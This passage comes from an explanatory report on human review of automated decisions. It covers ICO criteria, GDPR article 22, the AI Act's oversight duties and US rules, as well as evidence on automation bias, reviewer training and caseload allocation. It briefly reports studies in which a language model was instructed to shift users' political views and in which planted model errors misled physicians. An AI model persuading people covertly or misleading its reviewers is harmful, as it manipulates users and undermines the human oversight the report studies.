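- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training and expertise to know how the system works, what its results mean and where it can go wrong; and
- weigh the information on which the decision rests.

The first criterion excludes review after the office has applied the decision to someone. It also excludes the work of the people who designed the system, because they finished it before the case existed. Typing in a claimant's answers doesn't count either if the software then makes the decision.

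The second and third criteria overlap, but a reviewer can meet one without the other. A reviewer may be authorized in writing to change any recommendation but have to use a program that can't record a different amount. The Spanish police officers described earlier had the reverse problem when lowering a risk rating, since the rules only let them raise it.

The ICO gives one example of a process that counts as real human review. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This case is easy partly because a manager can understand a list of late arrivals at a glance. The example is less useful for judging the review of a score whose basis the manager cannot see.

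A reviewer should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person, so the ICO says ad hoc spot-checking is not sufficient. If the hypothetical reviewer examined 40 files thoroughly and let the other 360 through, the office would still have made 360 solely automated decisions that day.

None of the five criteria sets a minimum review time or catch rate. Time matters indirectly, because a reviewer has to take the relevant data into account. An office that allows one minute for a file containing a ten-page tenancy agreement will find it hard to show that the reviewer considered the agreement. But a simple claim with one payslip might take less than a minute to review properly, so no single minimum time could separate real review from rubber-stamping.

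Because the test concerns how the reviewer handles each case, it can favour a reviewer who catches fewer errors. The attentive reviewer in the earlier signal-detection example caught only about 17% of the errors, yet would probably meet all five criteria. The reviewer who concentrated on the handwritten files caught about 5 of the 8, but the office might struggle to show meaningful involvement in the 300 files that got 24 seconds each. Each claimant has an interest in having a person consider their case, but serving that interest does not always catch the most errors.

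The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved. This record protects an office that carries out real reviews, but a standard note such as "evidence considered" is little proof that one took place.

### Choosing to automate openly

Under the safeguards, an organisation that can't review its decisions properly can instead accept that they are automated, tell people so, and spend its reviewers' time on those who object. Whether this is lawful depends on the data it uses and the legal basis for the decision, but the 2025 reform made it easier for many UK organisations.

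If the invented office took this course and 20 of the day's 400 claimants asked for human intervention, the reviewer would have 21 minutes for each instead of 63 seconds. That is enough time to open the attachments and phone the claimant.

The disadvantage is that the office would depend on claimants to find its errors. If all 8 errors were wrong refusals and half of those claimants asked for intervention, even a faultless reviewer could correct only 4. Claimants who were ill, or who did not understand the letter, would be less likely to ask. People the software had wrongly paid would have little reason to complain. Still, an office whose reviewer approves everything catches none of the 8 and misleads claimants into thinking someone has already considered their case.

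An organisation that fails to recognise its decisions as automated neither reviews cases properly nor offers the safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO suspected that many of the employers in its recruitment inquiry were in this position. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), breaches can lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

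### When the UK guidance will be final

The ICO had not finalised its criteria by mid-November 2026. On 13 November, its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The consultation had closed on 29 May. Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance that summer, but the ICO's *Technology* listed it as under development, with a date of winter 2026.

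The statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making will take longer. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write it but impose no new duties on businesses. Arnold & Porter does not expect the code to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take it into account where relevant, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

The final text could still differ from the draft. In autumn 2026 the ICO was also gathering evidence on AI agents, programs that carry out several steps with little supervision. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) describes one of the ICO's questions, which concerned outcomes produced by a mix of automated and human decisions. If one program gathers the evidence, another summarises it and a human reviewer approves the result, the reviewer may not know what an earlier step left out.

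Organisations have little reason to wait for the final guidance, though. Article 22A is already in force, and Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* says the draft reinforces the regulator's long-standing view of human involvement. The ICO is keeping the old guidance available until the new version is final, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

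### The EU's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter than the UK version. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A token reviewer therefore creates a bigger legal risk in the EU, because the organisation needs one of these exceptions to automate the decision at all.

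European regulators said in 2018 that organisations cannot avoid article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The ICO's five criteria closely resemble these earlier ones. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on more practical guidance, which also covered working conditions such as time pressure.

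The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions, and Uber replied that a specialist team had reviewed them. The court was not persuaded that the team's involvement had been much more than symbolic. The case shows why a company needs evidence of what its reviewers did, and not only evidence that it has a review team.

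The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, widened the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely someone was to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the bank chose whether to lend.

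The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the agency knew how the score worked but could say that it decided nothing, while the lender made the decision but could not explain the score. It mattered to the ruling that, according to the German court, a poor score led the lender to refuse in almost every case.

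Under the ruling, a benefits office that buys scores from an outside company cannot rule out an automated decision just by having a reviewer at the end of the process, because the supplier may already have taken one by the time the score arrives. The court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. An agreement rate would be a poor threshold, because even a faultless reviewer agrees with good software nearly all the time. A better test would be whether the office still follows the score when a file contains good evidence against it, since that would mean the score effectively determines the outcome.

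UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling, but it does not bind them because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

### The AI Act's requirements

The EU's AI Act regulates the software and its use, whether or not a person makes the final decision. It classes some uses as high-risk, including evaluating job applicants, people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. Systems that do not materially influence decisions are not classed as high-risk unless they profile people. A benefits recommender will therefore normally remain under the AI Act, even if good human review takes the decision outside article 22 of the GDPR.

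The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Under article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

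Awareness is a modest requirement, and a reminder did little to help the pilots who acted on a false fire message. A provider could likewise put a warning about automation bias on every screen without helping reviewers catch more errors. Article 14 does more when it changes what the reviewer can see and do, for example by leading a provider to show the original payslip next to the figure the software read from it.

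Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. In general, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each caught half of the wrong matches and their mistakes were independent, a quarter of the wrong matches would get past both. Their mistakes probably would not be fully independent, since a poor photograph could mislead both people.

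Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefits office that gives well-designed software to an untrained clerk does not meet this duty. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to do the work, although the article sets no caseload limit.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, such as machinery. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, so the postponement does not permit token review.

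From 2 February 2025, article 4, on AI literacy, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. This covered ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of the Omnibus, to replace this duty with one for governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Employers should check the amended article itself, because the proposal is not a reliable guide to what they must do now. For reviewers of high-risk systems, article 26 is in any case the more specific requirement.

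### American rules on who must decide

The United States has no general equivalent of article 22, but some states regulate particular kinds of decision. Three rules from Arizona and California take different approaches.

| Rule | Who reviews or decides | What that person must do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona's HB 2175 | The health insurer's medical director | Individually review a denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations from another source | 1 July 2026 |
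| California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues | Decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | 1 January 2025 |
| California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making | A reviewer at the business | Understand how to use the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using such technology |

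The two health insurance laws require a person to take part. Arizona's wording would make bulk approval of denials hard to defend, because the medical director has to review each one. The ban on relying "solely" on a recommendation is weaker. A director who glanced at the medical record before following the software might claim not to have relied on the software alone, and that would be hard to disprove.

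Arizona's rule covers denials and lets insurers approve claims automatically. If the invented office likewise reviewed only refusals, and 80 of its 400 recommendations were refusals, its reviewer would have just over five minutes for each. The office would miss every wrong approval, but it might accept this if wrong refusals did much more harm than wrong approvals.

California's privacy regulations work more like the UK test. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and a business avoids them if its reviewer meets all three conditions in the table. Otherwise, the business must give people notice and information about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Under one exception, the business can instead offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. The rules cover hiring, dismissal, housing, lending and several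 other areas, but only for businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy law, so they would not cover a county benefits office.

### Whether requiring human oversight helps

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that laws of this kind rest on a mistake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep discretion over the outcome, and some called for "meaningful" human input. Green makes two objections to them.

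The first problem is that people cannot do what the policies expect. Legislators who require human review assume that reviewers will notice and correct bad recommendations without wrongly overriding too many good ones, but experiments often find that people do this poorly. Adding the word "meaningful" to the requirement doesn't help if nobody knows how to make review reliable.

The second objection is that, when the assumption is wrong, requiring human oversight can still reassure the public and make officials more willing to adopt a flawed system. The agency can answer criticism by pointing to the reviewer, and the reviewer may take the blame for errors that the agency and its supplier made likely. On this view, weak oversight can be worse than none, because without a reviewer the agency would have to defend the software on its merits.

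The evidence supports the first objection only in part. Wrong advice misled both students and experienced radiologists, but child-welfare workers in Allegheny County and senior radiology residents often resisted it, probably because they had independent evidence about the case. Whether review works therefore depends heavily on the conditions under which reviewers work, and a law that only requires a person to be present does not secure those conditions.

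The rules discussed above require more than a human's presence. The ICO's draft and California's privacy regulations require reviewers to consider relevant information, and the AI Act requires overseers to be competent and supported. A court or regulator could rely on these requirements to reject the most obvious rubber-stamping. However, they cover only the reviewer's situation and conduct, so an organisation could meet all of them with a reviewer who misses most errors.

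One reply to Green is that legislators, instead of assuming that people can review recommendations well, could require agencies to prove it. Before using a recommender, an agency would have to show that its reviewers, using the real screens at the planned caseload, catch an acceptable share of wrong recommendations without overriding too many correct ones. It would have to repeat the test when the software or the caseload changed.

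The AI Act already does something similar for software. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate their systems are, but deployers don't have to declare how many of the remaining errors their reviewers catch. Many public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. As part of that assessment, they must describe their oversight arrangements, which is much easier than testing them.

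Green's own proposal is close to this reply. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. Agencies would then have to submit that justification to public review before going ahead. The disagreement is therefore more about who has to prove that the review works, and when, than about whether people should ever review algorithms.

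Proof of performance also has difficulties. Reviewers may be more careful in a test than in their ordinary work, as the mammography results suggest. A regulator would also have to decide what catch rate is good enough, and the standard should differ between a late-payment notice and a decision to stop someone's income. Testing reviewers also assumes that the organisation knows what the right decision is. If a fraud score is unfair to poor neighbourhoods and the office's rules allow this, a reviewer could pass every test while accurately applying an unfair policy. Green's second objection still applies in that case, which is why he wants the public to be able to challenge the decision to use the system, as well as the quality of its review.

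## What training can and cannot do for reviewers

Laws that require reviewers to be trained do not establish whether training helps them catch errors. An employer can tell reviewers about automation bias, teach them how its software goes wrong, let them practise on cases the software got wrong, or have several of them decide the same cases and settle their differences. In experiments, practice with failures and a short lesson about automation bias have each reduced some kinds of error but not others. Researchers mostly tested people within hours of training them, so much less is known about whether the benefit lasts.

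### Telling reviewers about automation bias

The simplest training is a warning. The second study in Skitka's 2000 report to NASA tested three versions on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the simulated flight task described earlier. The experimenters told one group that it could check the computerised monitor's instructions against the gauges, and a second that it must. They told a third group that it must check, and also taught it about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them.

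| What students learned | Wrong instructions followed (average, of 6) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check, and people tend to make these two errors | 2.59 | 43% |

The lesson about errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with the first group. The order to check had no reliable effect by itself, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because people have no cue to check when an alert is missing, as they do when they see a wrong instruction.

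Even the best-trained group followed 43% of the instructions that reliable gauges contradicted, and Skitka does not report whether that group also rejected more correct instructions. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but the students' results suggest that a lesson can reduce the bias.

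Making people answer for their decisions is another common proposal. In an experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding them accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but the researchers made that comparison afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Warnings have worked better against deliberate persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a language model instructed to change their political views. A brief warning that such models can be told to persuade, and may present information selectively, reduced the change in people's beliefs by 48%. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Its participants also had an easier task than a benefits reviewer,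 because they had reason to discount everything the model told them on the subject, while the reviewer has to doubt 8 recommendations and accept the other 392.

Evaluations of broader AI literacy courses often don't measure how well people review a system's output. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who acted out the training of a language model rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 for a control group of 133. People who understand the technology better may review its output better, but a questionnaire can't establish that, as the pilots' answers about the false fire message showed.

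Some studies gave every participant the same preparation, so they can't show what effect it had. The physicians misled by a language model's planted errors had all taken a 20-hour course. The course evidently did not fully protect them, but they might have done worse without it. Recchia and colleagues likewise warned all their participants that the model was sometimes wrong, so they had no unwarned group for comparison.

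### Teaching how this system fails

From a general warning, reviewers learn that the software makes mistakes, but not where to look for them. In the version of the invented office where most errors are in files with handwritten payslips, a specific lesson could use several misread payslips to teach reviewers which digits the software confuses. They would then know that they can often check a recommendation by comparing one figure with the payslip. A general warning may only make reviewers more willing to override recommendations, while a specific lesson can also help them tell which ones are wrong.

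The evidence on what training does for reviewers is indirect, because it comes from comparing people who already differ in knowledge. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made their own identification before seeing an AI's advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 9.0% of the instances analysed and the cadets in 3.9%, though the cadets were no more likely to accept correct advice. The cadets were not randomly assigned to their training, so something else may explain the difference.

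*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that tutors were less likely than online workers to follow wrong AI suggestions about tutoring. This difference came from expertise, not a training course. In the same experiment, people followed wrong suggestions more often when they were shown the AI's written reasoning. Teaching reviewers to read the software's explanations is therefore no substitute for teaching them where it fails.

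Reviewers can sometimes catch errors without being trained to recognise them. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, for example, often resisted miscalculated risk scores without knowing about the fault. A partner at the consultancy KPMG therefore goes too far in claiming, in Business Today, that reviewers cannot "catch errors they have not been trained to recognise". Training on specific errors also has limits, because a lesson about handwriting will not help a benefits reviewer with a misread tenancy agreement, and somebody has to revise the lesson whenever the software changes.

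### Practice on cases where the machine is wrong

Reviewers can also learn about failures by experiencing them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared such experience with a warning alone. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by calling up readings from the life-support system.

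All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find faults without the aid. On another day they practised with the aid, after a warning that it could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly on all ten practice faults. For the others, it failed to report two, and the experimenter gave them feedback on whether they had noticed. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled 11 correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the last.

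At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only received a warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The groups were small, so these percentages represent roughly 8 out of 10 students and 2 out of 11. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%. By then, the students who had only been warned had experienced a real missed alarm, which seems to have had the same effect as the practice.

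Practice with missed alarms did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, in nearly equal proportions in the two groups. Most of those who did had not called up all the readings they needed to test it, but a fifth had. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, people practised with wrong diagnoses instead. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but did no more checking while the aid was silent.

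A benefits office should therefore train reviewers on cases where the software makes a wrong recommendation and cases where it fails to flag a problem. Reviewers who practise only on wrongly recommended refusals may learn to check refusals, but remain just as likely to miss an absent tenancy agreement when no warning appears.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected behaviour more than trouble-free use did. But in the coding experiment described earlier, one correct task may have been enough to undo the effect of a visible failure. The life-support experiment tested people on the day they practised, so it can't show how they would have done a month later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions periodic "reliance drills", in which an organisation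 tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. Such drills could repeat the lesson before people forget it, but how often they would be needed is uncertain.

### Calibration sessions

Practice with known errors relies on everyone agreeing on what an error is. Reviewers may not agree, so in calibration sessions several of them decide the same cases separately, then compare their answers and work out why they differ.

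People can differ widely even when they apply the same written rule. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis et al., 2026) describes a study of staff at three American hospitals who read patient records to measure the quality of care. They agreed on when sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, had begun in only 36% of cases, so the hospitals' measured performance depended substantially on who had read the records. If benefits reviewers disagreed as much, they would often disagree about whether an override had corrected an error or introduced one.

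The software engineer Spurthi Tallam argues in the Hindustan Times that it is important to find out why reviewers disagree, and that a majority vote throws away useful information. Suppose reviewers disagree about whether a student who is away during term belongs to his mother's household. If one of them misread the dates, the office corrects the mistake. If the guidance doesn't mention students, the office should amend it and look again at earlier decisions. If the file doesn't show where the student lives, someone has to ask. And if the law leaves the office a choice, a manager should make it so that the answer doesn't depend on which reviewer gets the file.

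Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because they may all share the same misunderstanding. They should write down their answers before the discussion so that they don't simply follow the most senior person, and someone who knows the rules should settle the final answer from the complete evidence. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows the effect of wrong answers. It scored the same decisions on 27 medical images against the original labels and then against corrected ones from independent radiologists. Measured over-reliance on the AI fell from 11.4% to 7.8%, so nearly a third of it had come from errors in the original labels. A trainer using those labels would have told some people that they had missed an error when they had read the image correctly.

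These findings are good reasons to hold calibration sessions, but they do not show that the sessions raise catch rates, because reviewers can agree with each other and still all defer to the software.

### What training cannot supply

A reviewer who has learned what to check still needs time to check it. Suppose a course teaches the reviewer to read every attachment, and half of the day's 400 files have one that takes two minutes to read. Reading the attachments would take 6 hours and 40 minutes of a seven-hour day, leaving 6 seconds for each of the other 200 files. The reviewer would soon stop doing what the course taught, and a refresher course would not help.

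Training can also increase false overrides. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. This improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In the invented office, a course might raise the number of errors caught from 3 to 6 a day but also raise the false override rate by one percentage point. The reviewer would then correct 3 more wrong recommendations a day but override about 4 more correct ones. Measuring only the course's effect on the catch rate could therefore make a harmful change look like a success.

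Reviewers may lose the skills they need to check decisions. Someone who used to calculate awards from payslips but now only approves them gets little practice at calculating. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared aids that automated different amounts of a control task. People who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to work by hand again. This was a laboratory task, and benefits reviewers may forget their rules more slowly, or more quickly if the rules change every year.

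New recruits may never acquire the skill. The KPMG partner argues that credit analysts and claims specialists used to build their judgement on junior work, which is often the first to be automated. The article is an opinion piece without data, but the problem is easy to see in an office that recruits reviewers who have never decided a claim. The partner's suggested remedies include periods of hands-on work and libraries of cases with planted errors. In the invented office, deciding five files a week without the software, at ten minutes each, would take 50 minutes, the time allowed for about 48 ordinary reviews. That is a small part of the 2,000 files in a five-day week, but a manager has to lower the target to make room for it.

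### A training day for the invented office

The office sets aside one working day and chooses 40 past cases. The software was right in 30 of them and wrong in 10, sometimes because it gave wrong advice and sometimes because it failed to give a warning. Two experienced caseworkers have independently read the full file and decided the correct answer for every case, including the 30 that nobody had questioned. The reviewer knows that some recommendations are wrong, but not how many or which.

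The reviewer first decides all 40 cases without seeing the recommendations, spending about six minutes on each. They then go through the cases again in a different order with the recommendations on screen, spending two minutes on each. This takes 5 hours and 20 minutes and leaves 100 minutes for feedback. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Software's recommendation | Cases | Right without seeing it | Right after seeing it |
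|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Correct | 30 | 27 | 29 |
| All | 40 | 35 | 34 |

When shown the recommendations, the reviewer catches five of the ten wrong ones and makes one false override in 30. If all five catches were among the 8 cases the reviewer got right on the first pass, the reviewer never found the correct answer in two of the missed cases and abandoned it in the other three. For the first two, the reviewer probably needs to learn a rule or how to find a document. For the other three, the trainer should ask what made the recommendation more convincing than the reviewer's own reading. The software probably has more influence at work than these three cases suggest, because there the reviewer sees the recommendation before forming a view.

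For each miss, the trainer opens the document that settles the case and asks whether the reviewer didn't open it, read it without making the right comparison, or saw the conflict and sided with the software. The trainer reviews the false override the same way, because feedback on misses alone might lead the reviewer to conclude that they should override more often.

Three months later, the reviewer takes the test again with 40 new cases in the same proportions and of similar difficulty, since repeating the old ones would test memory. Suppose they now catch 7 of the 10 errors but make 4 false overrides. The catch rate has risen from 50% to 70%, but the number of correct final decisions has fallen from 34 to 33. Sensitivity (*d'*) in the signal detection model has fallen from about 1.8 to about 1.6. The reviewer has become more willing to override but no better at telling right recommendations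 from wrong ones.

Even this conclusion is uncertain with so few cases. A reviewer whose true catch rate was still 50% would catch at least 7 out of 10 about one time in six. A larger office could train half its reviewers three months after the others and test everyone just before the second group's training. It could then pool the results and compare trained with untrained reviewers who had worked with the same software over the same period.

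The practice results also cannot predict how many errors the reviewer will catch at work, because 25% of the practice recommendations are wrong, compared with only 2% of ordinary ones. The reviewer from the earlier model, who has a *d'* of 2, adjusts to the error rate to make as few mistakes as possible.

| | Practice set, 25% wrong | Ordinary day, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Level of suspicion needed to override | 1.5 | 2.9 |
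| Errors caught | 6.7 of 10 | 1.4 of 8 |
| Catch rate | 67% | 17% |
| False overrides | 1.8 of 30 | 0.6 of 392 |

If the reviewer kept the practice threshold at work, they would catch about 5.4 of the 8 errors but wrongly override about 24 correct decisions, so more than four in five of their overrides would be wrong. Real reviewers won't adjust this precisely, but newly trained airport screeners also found a smaller share of threats when threats were rare.

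The practice errors may also be easier to find than the usual ones. The office can include only errors that somebody has discovered, often because a claimant complained, so the set will contain few wrong payments and none of the mistakes everyone has overlooked. A reviewer on a training day also knows it is a test and has minutes for each file instead of 63 seconds.

Lowering the practice error rate to 2% would be impractical, since a set with 10 errors would need 500 files, which is more than a full day's work even at the ordinary pace. The training day can show what a reviewer does not know and which recommendations sway them. To learn how many errors they catch at a 2% error rate, the office has to test them in the ordinary queue, over enough days to collect a useful number of errors.

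## Setting caseloads and the order of work

Training does not give a reviewer more time per file. The invented office has one reviewer for 400 cases in a seven-hour day, which allows 63 seconds each. If a careful review takes four minutes, one reviewer can complete only 105 a day, so the office needs 3.8 reviewers. It can hire more people, send fewer cases to the reviewer it has, or change the screen so that each check is quicker or more effective.

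### How many reviewers the work needs

The figure of 3.8 is correct only if reviewers spend all their paid time reviewing. If leave, training and phone calls take up a fifth of that time, the office needs five people.

Four minutes may also be too short. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a case study of an American state where experienced caseworkers checked food-benefit cases a second time before payment. Checking only income took them under five minutes per case, but the state's timing exercises put a broader check at about 7.5 minutes. At that pace a reviewer can check 56 cases a day, so 400 cases a day would need just over seven reviewers. A manager should therefore time staff on the office's own files, including the long ones, before setting a target.

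Suppose a four-minute review catches 80% of errors. Reviewing all 400 cases would take 1,600 minutes and catch 6.4 of the 8 errors, which is 250 minutes of staff time per error caught. In the earlier example, a wrong refusal did as much harm to a family as losing 2,000 minutes. If the errors are wrong refusals and the reviewers make few false overrides, the extra staff are easily worth their wages. But the office pays the wages and the family bears the harm, so an office can understaff its review and still look efficient.

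### One reviewer and 400 cases

If the office can't hire anyone, its reviewer can skim every file or read some of them carefully. The table compares the two options using invented assumptions. A four-minute review catches 80% of errors, and a skim catches 17%, the rate from the earlier signal-detection example. Each row assumes that the risk ranking puts a different share of the day's 8 errors among the top 100 cases.

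| How the reviewer spends the day | Errors in the files reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Skims all 400 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Reads the top 100, which hold 70% of the errors | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Reads the top 100, which hold 40% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Reads the top 100, which hold 25%, as a random 100 would | 2 | 1.6 |
| Reads the top 100, which hold 10% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With the good ranking, the reviewer catches more than three times as many errors as by skimming. Skimming catches more only if the top 100 files hold fewer than about 21% of the errors, which would make the ranking worse than picking files at random. That can happen if the ranking relies on last year's errors and a software update has since changed where errors occur.

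The 80% catch rate is optimistic. In the signal-detection model, a reviewer trying to make as few mistakes as possible needs a sensitivity (*d'*) of about 3.4 to catch 80% of errors in a queue where 5.6% of recommendations are wrong. The reviewer in the earlier example had a *d'* of 2. Four minutes with every document open might raise it to 3.4, but the office would have to test this. Even if the extra time didn't help, the reviewer would catch 34% of the errors in the top 100, or 1.9 errors, which is still more than by skimming. That rate is twice the rate for the full queue because errors are more common in the top 100.

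An office also shouldn't rank cases only by their chance of error, because it would then review a case with a 6% chance of a £50 mistake before one with a 2% chance of a £2,000 mistake. The expected loss is £3 in the first case and £40 in the second.

### Software that assigns the cases

Computer scientists have studied a more general version of this problem, called *learning to defer*. A system of this kind uses both the software's confidence and an estimate of how likely the reviewer is to be right, and gives each case to whichever is more likely to decide it correctly. If one reviewer were better than the software and all the other reviewers, a system with no limit on workload would send that person every case.

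*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on how many cases each reviewer can be given. Its system, DeCCaF, uses one model to estimate the right answer to a case and another to estimate each reviewer's chance of getting it wrong. It then assigns the whole batch to minimise the expected cost of errors within those limits.

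To see why the limit matters, suppose an office has 100 tenancy files and 100 payslip files, with 4 errors in each set, and two reviewers who can each check 100 files. Ann catches 90% of tenancy errors and 80% of payslip errors, while Ben catches 50% and 70%. Ann is better at both types, but she can't check all 200 files. If she takes the tenancy files and Ben takes the payslips, they catch 6.4 errors on average. If they swap, they catch 5.2.

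In fraud-detection tests, the assignment method DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. However, the researchers simulated the nine fraud analysts in each team, so the result shows that the method works if the model of the reviewers is about right. They also point out that when the software and the assignment rule are trained together, the software doesn't learn to handle the cases that would normally go to reviewers, so it will decide them badly on a day when several reviewers are off sick.

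*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that divides cases between a person and software based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled that day. It assumes that the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and later falls as they tire. On one of the paper's example curves, a reviewer with 400 cases would start at 90% accuracy, peak at 100% after 20 cases, decline fastest around the 150th and end near 70%. FALCON would send this reviewer hard cases early in the day and leave more of the later cases to the software.

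FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods when the division of work between person and software was the same. But the people in these tests were simulated too, and the researchers had programmed them to tire. The field evidence on decision fatigue is much less clear, and the adjustment wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't tire. FALCON also counts cases rather than minutes, so a ten-page tenancy agreement adds as much to a person's workload as a single payslip. Before buying anything, an office could test for fatigue by sending cases to its reviewers in random order and comparing their accuracy at different times of day.

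In either system, deferral changes the mix of cases that reach the reviewer, and the galaxy study described earlier suggests that an unbalanced mix can itself cause mistakes.

### Risk scores and AI flags in food benefits

Chohlas-Wood's simulation concerns SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors are 6% or more of the benefits they issue must help pay for those benefits. Many states already use statistical models to decide which cases staff should check again before payment. The simulation compares these models with a language model that reads each file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.

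Using federal audit records from 2024, Chohlas-Wood estimated what it would take to get 27 jurisdictions below 6%.

| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% (of 27) |
|---|---|
| Risk scores alone | 25 |
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| AI flags first, in order of risk, then unflagged cases | 26 |

In the median jurisdiction where both methods reached the target, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined the score with AI flags. AI flags alone did less well because a language model can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

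Much of the cost difference follows from the assumptions. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, 80% of flags point to a real error, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those, so each correction takes about 8 minutes. Checking an unflagged part of a file takes 10 minutes, and the reviewer corrects an error, if there is one, half the time. If one in ten of those parts contains an error, each correction takes 200 minutes. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions one at a time, but no language model read a real file. The costs also exclude building the system and correcting the errors found, and the simulation doesn't show whether the extra checks would delay payments or reduce wrongful refusals.

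In the combined method, reviewers check only the flags in a flagged case. This saves time, but it leads to omission errors because reviewers don't look for problems the system failed to flag. In the breast-screening study described earlier, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, even though they could look at the whole image. An office that adopted flags would need to test whether its reviewers still noticed problems in the rest of the file.

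### The 300 people whose files nobody reads

Selective review with a good ranking catches about three more errors a day than skimming. But it leaves 300 claimants without a human decision, and the ICO would regard the decisions on their claims as solely automated.

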